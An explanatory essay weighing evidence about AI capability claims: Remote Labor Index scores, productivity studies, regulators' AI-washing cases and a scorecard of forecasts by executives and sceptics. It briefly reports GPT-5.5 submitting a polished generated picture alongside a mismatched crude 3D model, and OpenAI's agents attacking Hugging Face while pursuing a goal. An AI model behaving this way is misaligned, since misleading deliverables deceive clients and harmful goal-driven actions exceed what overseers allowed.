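*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how often an AI agent can do a whole paid job alone. It uses 240 projects that professionals had already completed, most of them for clients on the freelance site Upwork. The projects include 3D models, animations, floor plans and data analysis. The average project had taken a person about 29 hours and cost $633, though half had cost $200 or less.

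An agent gets the client's instructions and files. People then judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the professional's. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that warns about dangers from AI, built the index with Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers.

| Date | Best agent | Projects done to a professional standard | Who published the result |
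|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best at launch | 2.5% (6 of 240) | Mazeika and colleagues |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% (10) | The index's makers |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% (38) | Center for AI Safety |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% (99) | Anthropic |

The early scores probably underestimated the agents. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, report that agents at first had only an hour per project and little of the software they needed. The benchmark's makers had improved these conditions by the time they tested Claude Opus 4.5, which still scored only about 4%. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticise their drafts. Some of the rise to 15.8% must come from these changes.

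The 41.3% figure comes from a table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which does not identify who ran the test or graded the work. Scale's staff normally grade the projects, and the benchmark's makers keep 230 of the 240 private, so the makers were probably involved. The table also lists 17.9% for Fable 5.1, close to the 15.8% that human graders gave its predecessor, which suggests that Anthropic's figures are comparable to the human graders' scores. GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%, and the standard error with 240 projects is about three points, so chance can't explain Fable 5.2's lead. Readers can look for later results on the public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

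Results depend heavily on whether people or software do the grading. The Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, which passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. In one case, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, along with a crude 3D model that didn't match it. A judge has to open the 3D file to discover the mismatch.

A score of 41.3% doesn't mean that AI could replace 41.3% of freelancers, because the index leaves out work that involves talking to clients, and a large share of its projects have visual or audio results. Brand and Burnham think even a very high score would mean people delegating more tasks to AI rather than whole professions disappearing. The index may also understate AI's ability in one respect, because a second human freelancer wouldn't always match the first one either.

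The client also has to pay for the failures. In July the testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project, and 15.8% of its results were acceptable. If it had spent the full amount every time, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, more than the average professional charged. With the same spending and Fable 5.2's success rate, the cost would be about $363. Real costs may be lower, since most projects didn't reach the limit, but the client must also spend time checking which results are acceptable.

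### Results that depend on the setting

Results from one kind of work can be a poor guide to another. In studies of writing and customer support that He and colleagues cite, less experienced workers gained most from AI. In the programming study that Utrecht University describes, only experienced programmers gained. At the company that tried to double its output, junior and senior engineers gained similar amounts.

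Estimates differ widely even among studies of programmers. Becker and colleagues point out that participants in an earlier experiment, which found a 56% speed-up, wrote a very basic web server. Few programmers do that at work, and models' training data probably includes many similar programs.

The length of a study can matter too. He and colleagues estimate that developers' output rose by only about 12% when they first used AI, and that the gain grew with use. They think short studies capture only this initial gain, which may explain some of the disagreement.

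The same problem could arise in teaching. Suppose one group of researchers tests an AI tutor in classrooms where teachers lead the lessons, and another tests one at a university where students use it alone. The first trial could find higher marks and the second lower ones without either being wrong.

A company advertising gains from AI tutoring and a critic warning of harm could then both truthfully cite a trial. A school would learn more by asking which trial most resembles its own lessons, and whether its pupils would use the tutor at all.

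### What customers' money shows

AI developers often answer sceptics by pointing to their sales. Customers spend their own money, so a purchase is better evidence than a developer's praise of its own product. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. The company also used Cursor until February 2026, but the researchers couldn't price that use, so total spending on the two tools probably rose less steeply.

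A purchase shows that the buyer expects a benefit, but the benefit may be modest. A company that pays a programmer $10,000 a month would recover $856 if the tool made the programmer's work about 9% more valuable. The same spending is consistent with a gain of 10% or a doubling of output. Buyers can also misjudge the gain, as METR's programmers did. Many of them kept using Cursor after the trial, and some said that working with AI took less effort, which benefits the user but is not what an employer is paying for.

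Adoption figures are even weaker evidence. He and colleagues cite surveys in which over 70% of developers used AI every day in 2026, but they also note that Shopify expects every employee to use AI effectively and that Coinbase dismissed engineers who didn't adopt it. Staff who must use a tool will appear in the figures whether or not it helps them. Sceptics can also overstate their case. One blog post is titled *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, but it says only that METR's later trial could not reliably establish the gains, which does not show that there were none.

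Customers may also have good reason to pay for an unreliable product. Suppose an agent saves two hours on each of 70 jobs and wastes one hour on each of the other 30. It fails 30% of the time but still saves its user 110 hours overall. This works only if the user notices the failures. If one of them is a payroll error that nobody finds until the end of the year, the developer will already have counted the sale, but the harm may outweigh the time saved.

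When a developer charges by the amount of text a model processes, failures can increase the developer's revenue, because an agent that needs three attempts uses about three times as much text as one that succeeds on the first.

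## Advertising claims examined by regulators and courts

American regulators, unlike researchers and journalists, can make a company hand over its internal records. An agency's case against a seller accused of lying about AI may therefore include what the company knew as well as what it advertised. In December 2023 Gary Gensler, then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets, used the term "AI washing" for false, misleading or exaggerated statements about a company's AI. O'Melveny's *SEC Targets “AI Washing” in Charges Against Two Investment Advisers* traces the term to "greenwashing", which means exaggerating a company's benefits to the environment.

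### What a seller may say

Under the law against deceptive business practices that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces, sellers must have evidence for a specific, checkable claim when they make it. A company that advertises its software as 95% accurate based on a guess breaks the law even if a later test confirms the figure. It is less clear how much evidence is enough. In *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), Crowell & Moring notes that the standards for AI are still developing and expects that sellers will need information about how a model was tested and trained.

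The law lets advertisers use vague praise, or puffery, without evidence because sensible buyers don't take it as a statement of fact. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who can safely call himself the best ulcer doctor in the world because nobody can check the claim. "The smartest assistant you'll ever meet" is also puffery, but adding a named rival, a table of test scores or a number, such as "answers 98% of questions correctly", can turn the boast into a claim that needs evidence. This gives cautious sellers a reason to stay vague, so readers should infer very little from vague praise.

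False statements to investors have harsher consequences than false advertising. The FTC's main remedy for a first advertising offence is an order to stop, and a company that later breaks the order can be fined up to $53,088 for each violation. To force an unwilling company to compensate customers, the agency may have to win one case and then bring another (DLA Piper, 2026). When a company misleads investors, the SEC can seek a fine straight away, and prosecutors can ask for a prison sentence if the statement was deliberately false.

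The SEC can bring a case over a forecast that was merely careless. GenesisAI raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 people between 2019 and 2024, partly by projecting revenue of up to $250 million a year. According to the SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026), the company's marketplace for AI models was never commercially viable, and its customer waiting list didn't exist. The SEC alleged only that the company and its founder should have known the projections had no reasonable basis. They settled in August 2026 without admitting the allegations, and the founder agreed to pay about $109,000.

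### A real figure for the wrong kind of text

Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool meant to detect whether a person or an AI had written a text. Its website advertised 98.3% accuracy on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, alleges that Workado had neither built nor adjusted the model behind the tool. Students in Norway had made it for an undergraduate thesis and released it publicly. They had trained it on summaries of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, but Workado told customers that the training material included blog posts, essays and Wikipedia.

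The 98.3% came from the students' own tests on academic text, but Workado's customers mostly wanted to check marketing copy and other everyday writing. The students had also tested non-academic text and published those results alongside the figure Workado quoted. Their best accuracy on a mixture of human and AI writing was 74.5%, and the model recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

The FTC then simplified the numbers in its own favour. In April 2025, it announced the case and gave the tool's accuracy on general text as 53%, and an official said that it "did no better than a coin toss". But 53.2% is the share of AI-written texts that the model correctly flagged, and accuracy also counts the human texts it correctly cleared. If that figure and the 74.5% accuracy figure come from one test with equal numbers of AI and human texts, the model must have cleared about 95.8% of the human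 texts, whereas a coin toss would have cleared half. On those assumptions, about 93% of the texts it flagged were written by AI, as were about a third of those it cleared.

The formal complaint is more careful than the press release. It makes the coin-toss comparison only for customers who want to know whether a detector would catch their AI-written copy, and 53.2% is the right figure for them. Workado's claim was still badly wrong for its paying customers. But a regulator's press release deserves some of the caution readers would apply to a company's, since its writers also choose which number to put first.

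The FTC's final order against Workado, issued in August 2025, forbids the company to advertise how well its detectors work without "competent and reliable evidence". The order required no payment and normally lasts 20 years. According to the FTC's explanation of the terms, *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the company must also describe its evidence on its website within a day of making such a claim. AI developers usually don't publish the settings behind their benchmark scores, and no comparable rule requires them to.

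### A robot lawyer that nobody tested

DoNotPay advertised its subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC took this, together with the rest of the advertising, as a claim that the chatbot could replace a human lawyer. It alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether the chatbot's documents and advice were as good as a lawyer's, and had not hired any lawyers to check them. In letters to members of the public who commented on the case, the FTC also mentioned a claim that the service could find breaches of the law on a small business's website using only the customer's email address.

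DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. The FTC didn't need to prove that the chatbot gave bad advice, because selling it as a lawyer's equal without checking whether it was one was enough. The case is therefore good evidence about DoNotPay's advertising, but the Stanford tests of legal research tools are a better guide to how well a chatbot can do legal work.

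### People doing the software's work

The most serious accusation concerns Nate, a shopping app whose founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $40 million. Users could supposedly buy a pair of trainers from any shop's website with one tap, and Nate's AI would choose the size, fill in the address and pay. Saniger told investors that the app could do this "without human intervention", apart from a few unusual cases. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* alleges that the automation rate was "effectively zero" and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre typed in the orders.

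Nate acquired AI technology and hired data scientists to improve it, but prosecutors say the technology never completed purchases consistently. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026) adds that Saniger allegedly quoted a success rate of 93% to 97% and gave investors' orders priority so they would go through smoothly.

Investors who tried the app would have learned almost nothing about its AI, because the trainers were about equally likely to arrive whether software or a person had ordered them (a likelihood ratio close to 1). The informative evidence was on an internal dashboard that showed how often the software had worked by itself. Saniger allegedly restricted access to it and told people the figures were a trade secret. By Grossman's reasoning about sellers who withhold information, such secrecy is a bad sign.

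These are allegations, and Saniger has pleaded not guilty. In June 2026, Quinn Emanuel described his case as the first about AI disclosures to head for trial rather than settle. The court had set a status conference for 5 November. A verdict would show how far the law on AI washing reaches, which the settlements haven't tested.

Presto Automation settled a similar accusation in January 2025. It had claimed that its voice software removed the need for staff to take orders at drive-through restaurants. Holland & Knight (2025) reports that, according to the SEC, the vast majority of orders needed human help. Quinn Emanuel sees the same pattern in frauds unrelated to AI, such as the truck maker Nikola's video of a prototype that seemed to be driving but was rolling down a hill.

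### Other AI claims

In March 2024, the SEC brought its first cases about AI washing, against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. It charged them under rules that include a ban on untrue statements of important facts in an adviser's advertising (SEC, 2024). Both settled without admitting or denying the findings. The table lists their claims with two others that Quinn Emanuel and the FTC describe.

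| Company | What it claimed | What the agency found or alleged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia | Its AI used clients' data to "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big" | It did not have the AI it described | $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | The claim was false, and so was its claim to offer a tax-saving service | $175,000 penalty |
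| Kubient | Its AI stopped about 300% more advertising fraud than rival products | It had analysed no actual data | Former chief executive sentenced to a year and a day in a related accounting case |
| Air AI | People who bought its services were likely to earn a lot | It misrepresented both the earnings and how well the services worked | $18 million judgment, of which its operators must pay $50,000 |

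Air AI's operators will pay less than a third of one percent of the judgment because they can't afford the rest. The FTC may therefore do little to deter dishonest sellers that spend their income quickly.

Cox Media Group, an American media company, sold advertisers a service named "Active Listening", which supposedly used AI to pick up conversations near people's smart devices and target advertisements. The FTC alleged that the service did not do this. According to *Cox Media Group is paying $880,000 to settle FTC charges* (2026), it resold email lists from data brokers. Cox settled for $880,000, and two smaller marketing firms paid another $50,000 between them. The Desk's *FTC finalizes settlement with Cox Media over AI-based advertising product* (2026) reports that the money is meant to partly reimburse customers. The FTC said the companies would have broken the law even if the service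 had worked, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Fines Cox Media Group Over Deceptive Ad Targeting Claims* (2026).

Cox's case partly supports the suspicion that AI companies advertise by sounding dangerous, because it shows that a company may invent an alarming ability if customers will pay for it. But Cox presented the eavesdropping to advertisers as a benefit, not a warning.

### Recognising the pattern

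In nearly all of these cases the claim was specific enough to be proved wrong, and the company either had no evidence for it or had better evidence against it. The claims were usually wrong about something customers couldn't see, such as the kind of text used in a test or the number of people working in a call centre. Buyers can ask about these details, since an accuracy figure is useful only if they know what material it was measured on, and a claim of automation only if they know what share of jobs the software finished without help.

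Announcements from leading developers can have milder versions of the same gaps. For example, Google's "single prompt" for an operating system contained thousands of lines.

### What companies promise in the small print

Microsoft markets Copilot, its AI assistant, as useful for all sorts of tasks, but in terms of use effective 24 October 2025, Microsoft (2025) told users that Copilot "is for entertainment purposes only" and that they shouldn't rely on it for important advice. Gizmodo traced a version of this wording to the first terms, in February 2023, when Copilot was a chatbot attached to the Bing search engine. After people began to mock the wording in 2026, a Microsoft spokesperson called it "legacy language" that no longer reflected how people use Copilot, and ITPro reported that the company would change it in the next update.

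Critics often contrasted this sentence with Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella's praise for Copilot's accuracy on an earnings call in January. The contrast is less damning than it looked because, according to TechRound, he was talking about Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for office work, and the terms don't normally apply to that product.

A disclaimer is also weak evidence that a product is bad. Microsoft's lawyers would want one whether Copilot was wrong once in ten answers or once in ten thousand, just as Anthropic's lawyers wanted every conceivable risk in its prospectus. Rivals limit their liability too, so disclaimers don't help a customer choose between them. Microsoft's actions are better evidence of what it thinks people use Copilot for. After the October test of voting questions, the company said it had improved Copilot's answers, which it would hardly have done if it thought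 people used Copilot only as a toy.

Terms of use are more informative about who pays for a mistake. Under Microsoft's terms, users are "solely responsible" for anything Copilot does on their behalf and for the consequences. If an agent books the wrong flight, the customer pays, which is the opposite of the warranty Grossman described.

Small print doesn't excuse false advertising. American regulators judge an advertisement by its overall impression, so a line in Workado's terms saying that results may vary could not have justified its claim of 98.3% accuracy.

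### What the cases leave out

None of the companies in these cases develops a leading language model. Most are small, and several had bought or borrowed the AI they were advertising. Their claims were also easy to refute, because it is easier for a prosecutor to prove that software completes no purchases than that a benchmark score is five points too high. The cases show that false claims about AI occur, but not how common they are or whether OpenAI, Google and Anthropic make them.

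The absence of a case against a company is weak evidence that its claims are accurate. The FTC filed only three cases about deceptive AI marketing between April 2025 and February 2026, according to DLA Piper (2026). An article on Mondaq says the agency has narrowed its work on AI to false claims about products, and Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes the SEC's current policy as "quality over quantity". If 30% of AI companies made seriously misleading claims, and regulators acted against 2% of those companies and none of the honest ones, a company that had faced no action would still have a 29.6% chance of being misleading.

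Regulators may also have their own reasons for choosing cases. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, told Congress in April 2026 that these cases encourage growth in the AI market.

No agency in these cases ruled on a claim that a model is dangerous. The FTC's law protects people misled by sellers, usually into buying something, and it would be hard to show that a warning about human extinction had misled a customer in that way. Investors also have little reason to sue over an exaggerated danger. A developer would therefore run much less legal risk by overstating its model's powers in a warning than in an advertisement, even if both impressed the same investors.

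## Predictions compared with what happened

Regulators rarely examine forecasts about AI, but anyone can check a forecast after its date has passed, provided it gives a date and describes something other people can observe. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026) quotes Sam Altman's claims that AI will "fix" the climate and bring "universal extreme wealth for everybody". These claims have no date, so nobody can ever show that they were wrong. Gary Marcus's 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* has the same defect. OpenAI released ChatGPT eight months later, and enthusiasts have quoted the title against him ever since. He answers that he was writing about truthfulness and reasoning, where the problems remain.

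A scorer can produce almost any record by choosing which forecasts to count. Even a fair sample of ten tells us little. A forecaster who is right 70% of the time has a 15% chance of getting five or fewer right out of ten, and someone guessing by coin toss has a 17% chance of getting seven or more. The table includes successful and failed forecasts from both camps. It keeps words like "may" in the forecasts, because a forecast that something may happen is never strictly false.

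| Forecast | Made | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman: AI agents "may" join the workforce and materially change companies' output | January 2025 | End of 2025 | Mostly missed |
| Mark Zuckerberg: Meta will "probably" have an AI that is "a sort of mid-level engineer" | January 2025 | End of 2025 | Too vague to score |
| Amodei: AI writing "90 percent of the code" | March 2025 | September 2025 | Missed |
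| Amodei: AI "may" be writing "essentially all of the code" | March 2025 | March 2026 | Missed |
| Amodei: AI could remove half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% | May 2025 | 2026 to 2030 | Open |
| Altman: systems that find "novel insights" are likely to arrive | June 2025 | End of 2026 | Correct |
| Marcus: no massive advance, and no robust solution to hallucinations | March 2024 | End of 2024 | Right on hallucinations, arguable on the advance |
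| Marcus: no human-level general AI, and agents "far from reliable" | January 2025 | End of 2025 | Correct |
| Terence Tao: FrontierMath's hardest problems will resist AI "for several years at least" | November 2024 | 2027 or later | Missed |
| Daniel Litt: AI won't match the best mathematics papers of 2025 at a similar cost | March 2025 | 2030 | Open, but Litt expects to be wrong |

### How much of the code AI writes

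Amodei made his forecast about code on 10 March 2025, in an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He was talking about programming in general, and on that reading the forecast was far off. After six months, The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot, to grade it, and Claude gave it an F. In January 2026, Fortune cited estimates that AI wrote about 30% of Microsoft's code (in April 2025) and about 29% of new Python functions by American programmers on GitHub.

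In October 2025, Amodei defended the forecast by saying it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When his interviewer, Marc Benioff of Salesforce, asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, Amodei answered that it was true "on many teams" but not uniformly. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that AI wrote about half of the code that Anthropic's staff merged into shared projects, and 90% only on a minority of teams. Counting single-use scripts would bring the share closer to 90%. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, relied partly on private conversations with Anthropic's staff. The post's author puts the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 20%, so he had no obvious motive to understate what AI can do.

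He was more troubled by the defence than by the miss. Amodei had said "three to six months", which the author treated as roughly a 65% chance of success by the six-month mark. Amodei had therefore given a 35% chance to what happened. Someone who had thought a miss 80% likely would beat him by

log₂(0.80/0.35) ≈ 1.2 bits,

where one bit means giving the actual outcome twice the probability that the other person gave it. That is a modest penalty. The author wants executives to make more short-term forecasts that outsiders can check, and worries that his own post might discourage them.

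Later figures suggest that the forecast was reasonable but too early. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude's share of the company's merged code was in the low single digits before February 2025 and above 80% in May 2026. Amodei was closer to the truth than a sceptic who expected the share to stay small, at least at Anthropic.

Anthropic's staff and the press still tended to round the figures up. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, wrote that AI generated "pretty much 100%" of the code across the company, while Fortune gave a range of 70–90%. The Decoder gave the May figure as "over 90%" in its headline but as more than 80% in the article.

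The share of code is also a poor guide to how much more work people finish. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this "almost certainly" overstates the gain. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the typical estimate was that they produced four times as much with AI as without it. Anthropic thinks that figure is somewhat high too, which is sensible because METR's programmers badly misjudged their own speed.

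### Jobs

Amodei told Axios in May 2025 that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. That period runs from May 2026 to May 2030, so the forecast has not failed. But US unemployment was only 4.2% in June 2026, and reaching even 10% would put about ten million more people out of work.

Some of the best evidence against the forecast comes from Anthropic. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an essay by Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics. McCrory found that unemployment had not risen more among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate than among workers in less exposed jobs. He also forecast that AI would not noticeably raise unemployment by July 2027. However, he found that employers had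 been hiring fewer young people for the most exposed jobs. If Amodei's forecast is going to come true, it should do so there first.

If Anthropic's job warnings were purely advertising, it would be odd for the company to let its head of economics contradict them. A cynic could reply that Anthropic benefits from both messages, because it sells to employers and its critics are voters.

Amodei's message has also changed. In May 2026 he suggested that if AI did 90% of a job, people would expand the remaining 10% and become far more productive. By June he was saying that lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". Changing a forecast in response to evidence is good practice, but neither newer version has a number or a date, so only the 2025 version can be scored.

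### The same year, seen by Altman and Marcus

In January 2025 Altman and Marcus made opposing forecasts about AI agents. Altman wrote on his blog that the first agents might join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. Marcus wrote in a list of 25 predictions for the year that companies would hype agents endlessly but that agents would be far from reliable, except perhaps in narrow uses.

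Marcus won. That October the best agent on the Remote Labor Index completed 2.5% of its freelance projects to a professional standard. Altman's prediction was perhaps a few months early for programming, since most of the increase in output at the software company studied by He and colleagues came in early 2026. Most of Marcus's other predictions for the year came true. In many of them he predicted that nothing dramatic would happen within twelve months, which is a safe prediction for most technologies in most years, but he deserves credit for making it when the companies were saying the opposite.

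Altman did better in June 2025, when he wrote that 2026 would probably bring systems that could "figure out novel insights". OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations confirmed that prediction. In October 2025 he also announced a goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026. He never defined the term, but a system that solves a Millennium Prize problem would seem to exceed what an intern could do.

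A larger test of Marcus's predictions is his bet with Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. One task is to turn ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check, which AI systems now do routinely for some proofs. Another is to write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, which AI seems much less likely to do by then.

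### The year in mathematics

Sceptics have done worst on mathematics, which is also the fairest subject to judge them on because a proof is right or wrong whatever anyone's motives are. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, high-school mathematics still challenged the models in mid-2024. Early in 2026 Epoch AI thought it likely that AI would "soon" solve problems that no human had solved. Around then, Scientific American reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 Erdős problems into the "solved" column, mostly by finding overlooked old papers. So the mathematicians who ridiculed OpenAI's claim about GPT-5 in October 2025 were right about what the model had done.

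Anyone who concluded that models could only search would have been wrong. By July 2026, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) credited AI with significant autonomous contributions to research. On 6 October, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a single year was four. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem.

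Some critics suspected that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples, which a long search might turn up by chance. Counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results in djbinder's count of the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found a similar share, 21%, in OpenAI's October release.

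Leech and colleagues also compared the release with what OpenAI had led people to expect. OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, so the 372 results are a success rate of about 9%, compared with the 45% given in an earlier announcement. OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as full solutions, which is about 6% of the problems it tried. Within four days it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. Forty-two percent of the results came with a complete computer-checked proof. Only ten papers included the prompts, so outsiders can't easily work out how much help the model had.

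AI's progress surprised even mathematicians. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens wrote that he had considered one of the results "complete science fiction". Tao expected AI models to take years to solve FrontierMath's hardest problems, but 19 months later Epoch AI measured a model at 88% on the hardest part of the benchmark. Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto whom Epoch AI describes as "sometimes skeptical and sometimes enthusiastic", gave odds of three to one in his bet, so he must have thought he had at least a 75% chance of winning. Within a year he said he expected to lose.

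Some sceptics now ask what the results are for. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results. He thinks that anyone who harps on this misunderstands mathematics, because people find uses for new ideas only after they have understood them. He may well be right, but a buyer can learn little about whether a model will help with payroll from its work on the Riemann hypothesis.

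"Models cannot reason" is harder to score than "models cannot do new mathematics", since people disagree about what reasoning is. The claim is false if reasoning includes finding a long proof that experts had missed, but models still fall short if reasoning means getting easy things right every time.

### What neutral forecasters expected

Companies and their critics both have something to gain from their forecasts, so it helps to look at people who are rewarded only for accuracy. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for specialists and for "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests. One question was whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. The specialists gave this a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that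 standard in July 2025. On a logarithmic score, the specialists beat the superforecasters by log₂(8.6/2.3), or about 1.9 bits, but both groups had thought the result unlikely.

Even extrapolating the existing trend would have underestimated progress. METR measures the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model completes about half of the time. Anthropic describes these as tasks that models can "reliably" complete, which overstates a success rate of about half. In early 2025 the best models could complete tasks of about an hour and a half, and that length had been doubling every seven months. At that rate it would have reached about five hours a year later. By Anthropic's account of METR's results, Claude Opus 4.6 reached twelve hours.

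The institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which is collecting forecasts over three years from more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes The Economist's remark, in an article about the panel, that people may make some of the grandest claims "with at least one eye on marketing". The panel could eventually test this. According to a summary of its first results, industry leaders are far more optimistic than the experts or the public. If they are exaggerating for gain, their forecasts should turn out less accurate. Few of the panel's questions have come due.

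Neutral bodies make mistakes too. An early question asked the panel what share of its members would eventually pick each of several scenarios as the best description of AI progress, and the Forecasting Research Institute's report treated the answers as the scenarios' probabilities. But a panelist could be sure that a quarter of the panel would pick "rapid" progress without believing that rapid progress had a 25% chance. The institute corrected the report after a reader pointed out the error.

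AI systems also enter forecasting contests, where a model can't have memorised the answers because nobody knows them yet. The forecasting website Metaculus has regularly compared teams of professional forecasters with the best bots. The professionals led by about 11 points in the third quarter of 2024, 9 in the next, then 18, then 20 in spring 2025. These results suggested that the bots were falling behind, although the margins of error were around ten points. By spring 2026 the gap had almost gone, and in summer the professionals led by only 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. AI systems also took the top two places in September's Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines.

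### Crying wolf

Jones, who writes for the British campaign Pull the Plug, argues that people no longer know what to believe because technology executives have raised so many false alarms. He lists warnings about jobs, extinction and loss of control and says that none of it has happened. He also cites Bill Gates's 2004 prediction that spam would be gone in two years and Elon Musk's prediction fifteen years ago that a man would walk on Mars within ten. Jones still thinks that the risk of rogue AI building bioweapons or attacking infrastructure is serious, and that the exaggeration makes it harder to see.

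The trouble with his list is that many of the warnings aren't due yet. Evan Hubinger, for example, gives a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. A listener might start out thinking it equally likely that Hubinger is right and that there is no danger at all. If Hubinger is right and the risk is spread evenly over the decade, the chance of a first year without a disaster is 99%, compared with 100% if there is no danger. After such a year, the listener's belief in Hubinger's estimate should fall from 50% to 49.7%, and after ten such years to 47%, so the absence of a disaster is very weak evidence against a warning like this.

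Suppose a good forecaster's predictions come true 65% of the time and an exaggerator's only 30%. The exaggerator is then twice as likely to miss a predicted date (70% against 35%). If a listener starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that he is hearing the good forecaster, three misses in a row should lower that to 11%, assuming the misses are independent. Each hit raises the odds that the forecaster is good by a factor of about 2.2, so a critic who counts only the misses can make almost anyone look like an exaggerator.

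Amodei answered the charge of hype by telling Axios that sceptics should ask themselves, "Well, what if they're right?" That possibility is a good reason to prepare for a danger, but it isn't evidence that the danger exists, and the same argument could be made for any sufficiently frightening claim.

Warnings about smaller harms can build up a track record, unlike warnings about extinction. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about losses from cybercrime and smaller AI disasters as well as catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity. Some warnings about smaller harms have come true. People had worried for years that agents would do damage while pursuing a goal, and in 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Other successes depend on the company's own judgment. Amodei said in March 2025 that Anthropic's models might that year become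 able to help an unskilled person do dangerous work that used to need a PhD in virology. Two months later Anthropic switched on the safeguards meant for such models, but only because it could not rule out that ability.

### The mistakes each camp tends to make

Developers have mostly been wrong about when AI would change ordinary work. Amodei's forecast about code and Altman's about agents were both too early, and both errors made the companies' products look better. Sceptics have been good at predicting that next year's systems will still be unreliable, but poor at predicting what the best systems will never do.

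Experts both overestimated and underestimated AI progress before large language models existed. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still employ many radiologists. Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best Go programs, guessed in 2014 that a machine might need another ten years to beat the top players. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo did it in less than two.

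Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2026 that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". An error of a year or two is small in a forecast about the next decade, but it makes a forecast about the next three to six months useless, so his claims about where AI is heading deserve more weight than the dates he attaches to them.

There is too little evidence to judge either camp's predictions about mass unemployment, and none to judge those about extinction. Several forecasts can be checked soon. *Claude Code is the Inflection Point* (O'Laughlin, Ontiveros and Nanos, February 2026) predicted that Claude Code would write at least 20% of public changes on GitHub by the end of the year, up from 4%. Amodei told the World Economic Forum in January that AI might be six to twelve months from handling most software engineering. Anthropic has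 said that it expects extremely powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's author worries that if this doesn't happen, the company will admit it late or not at all.
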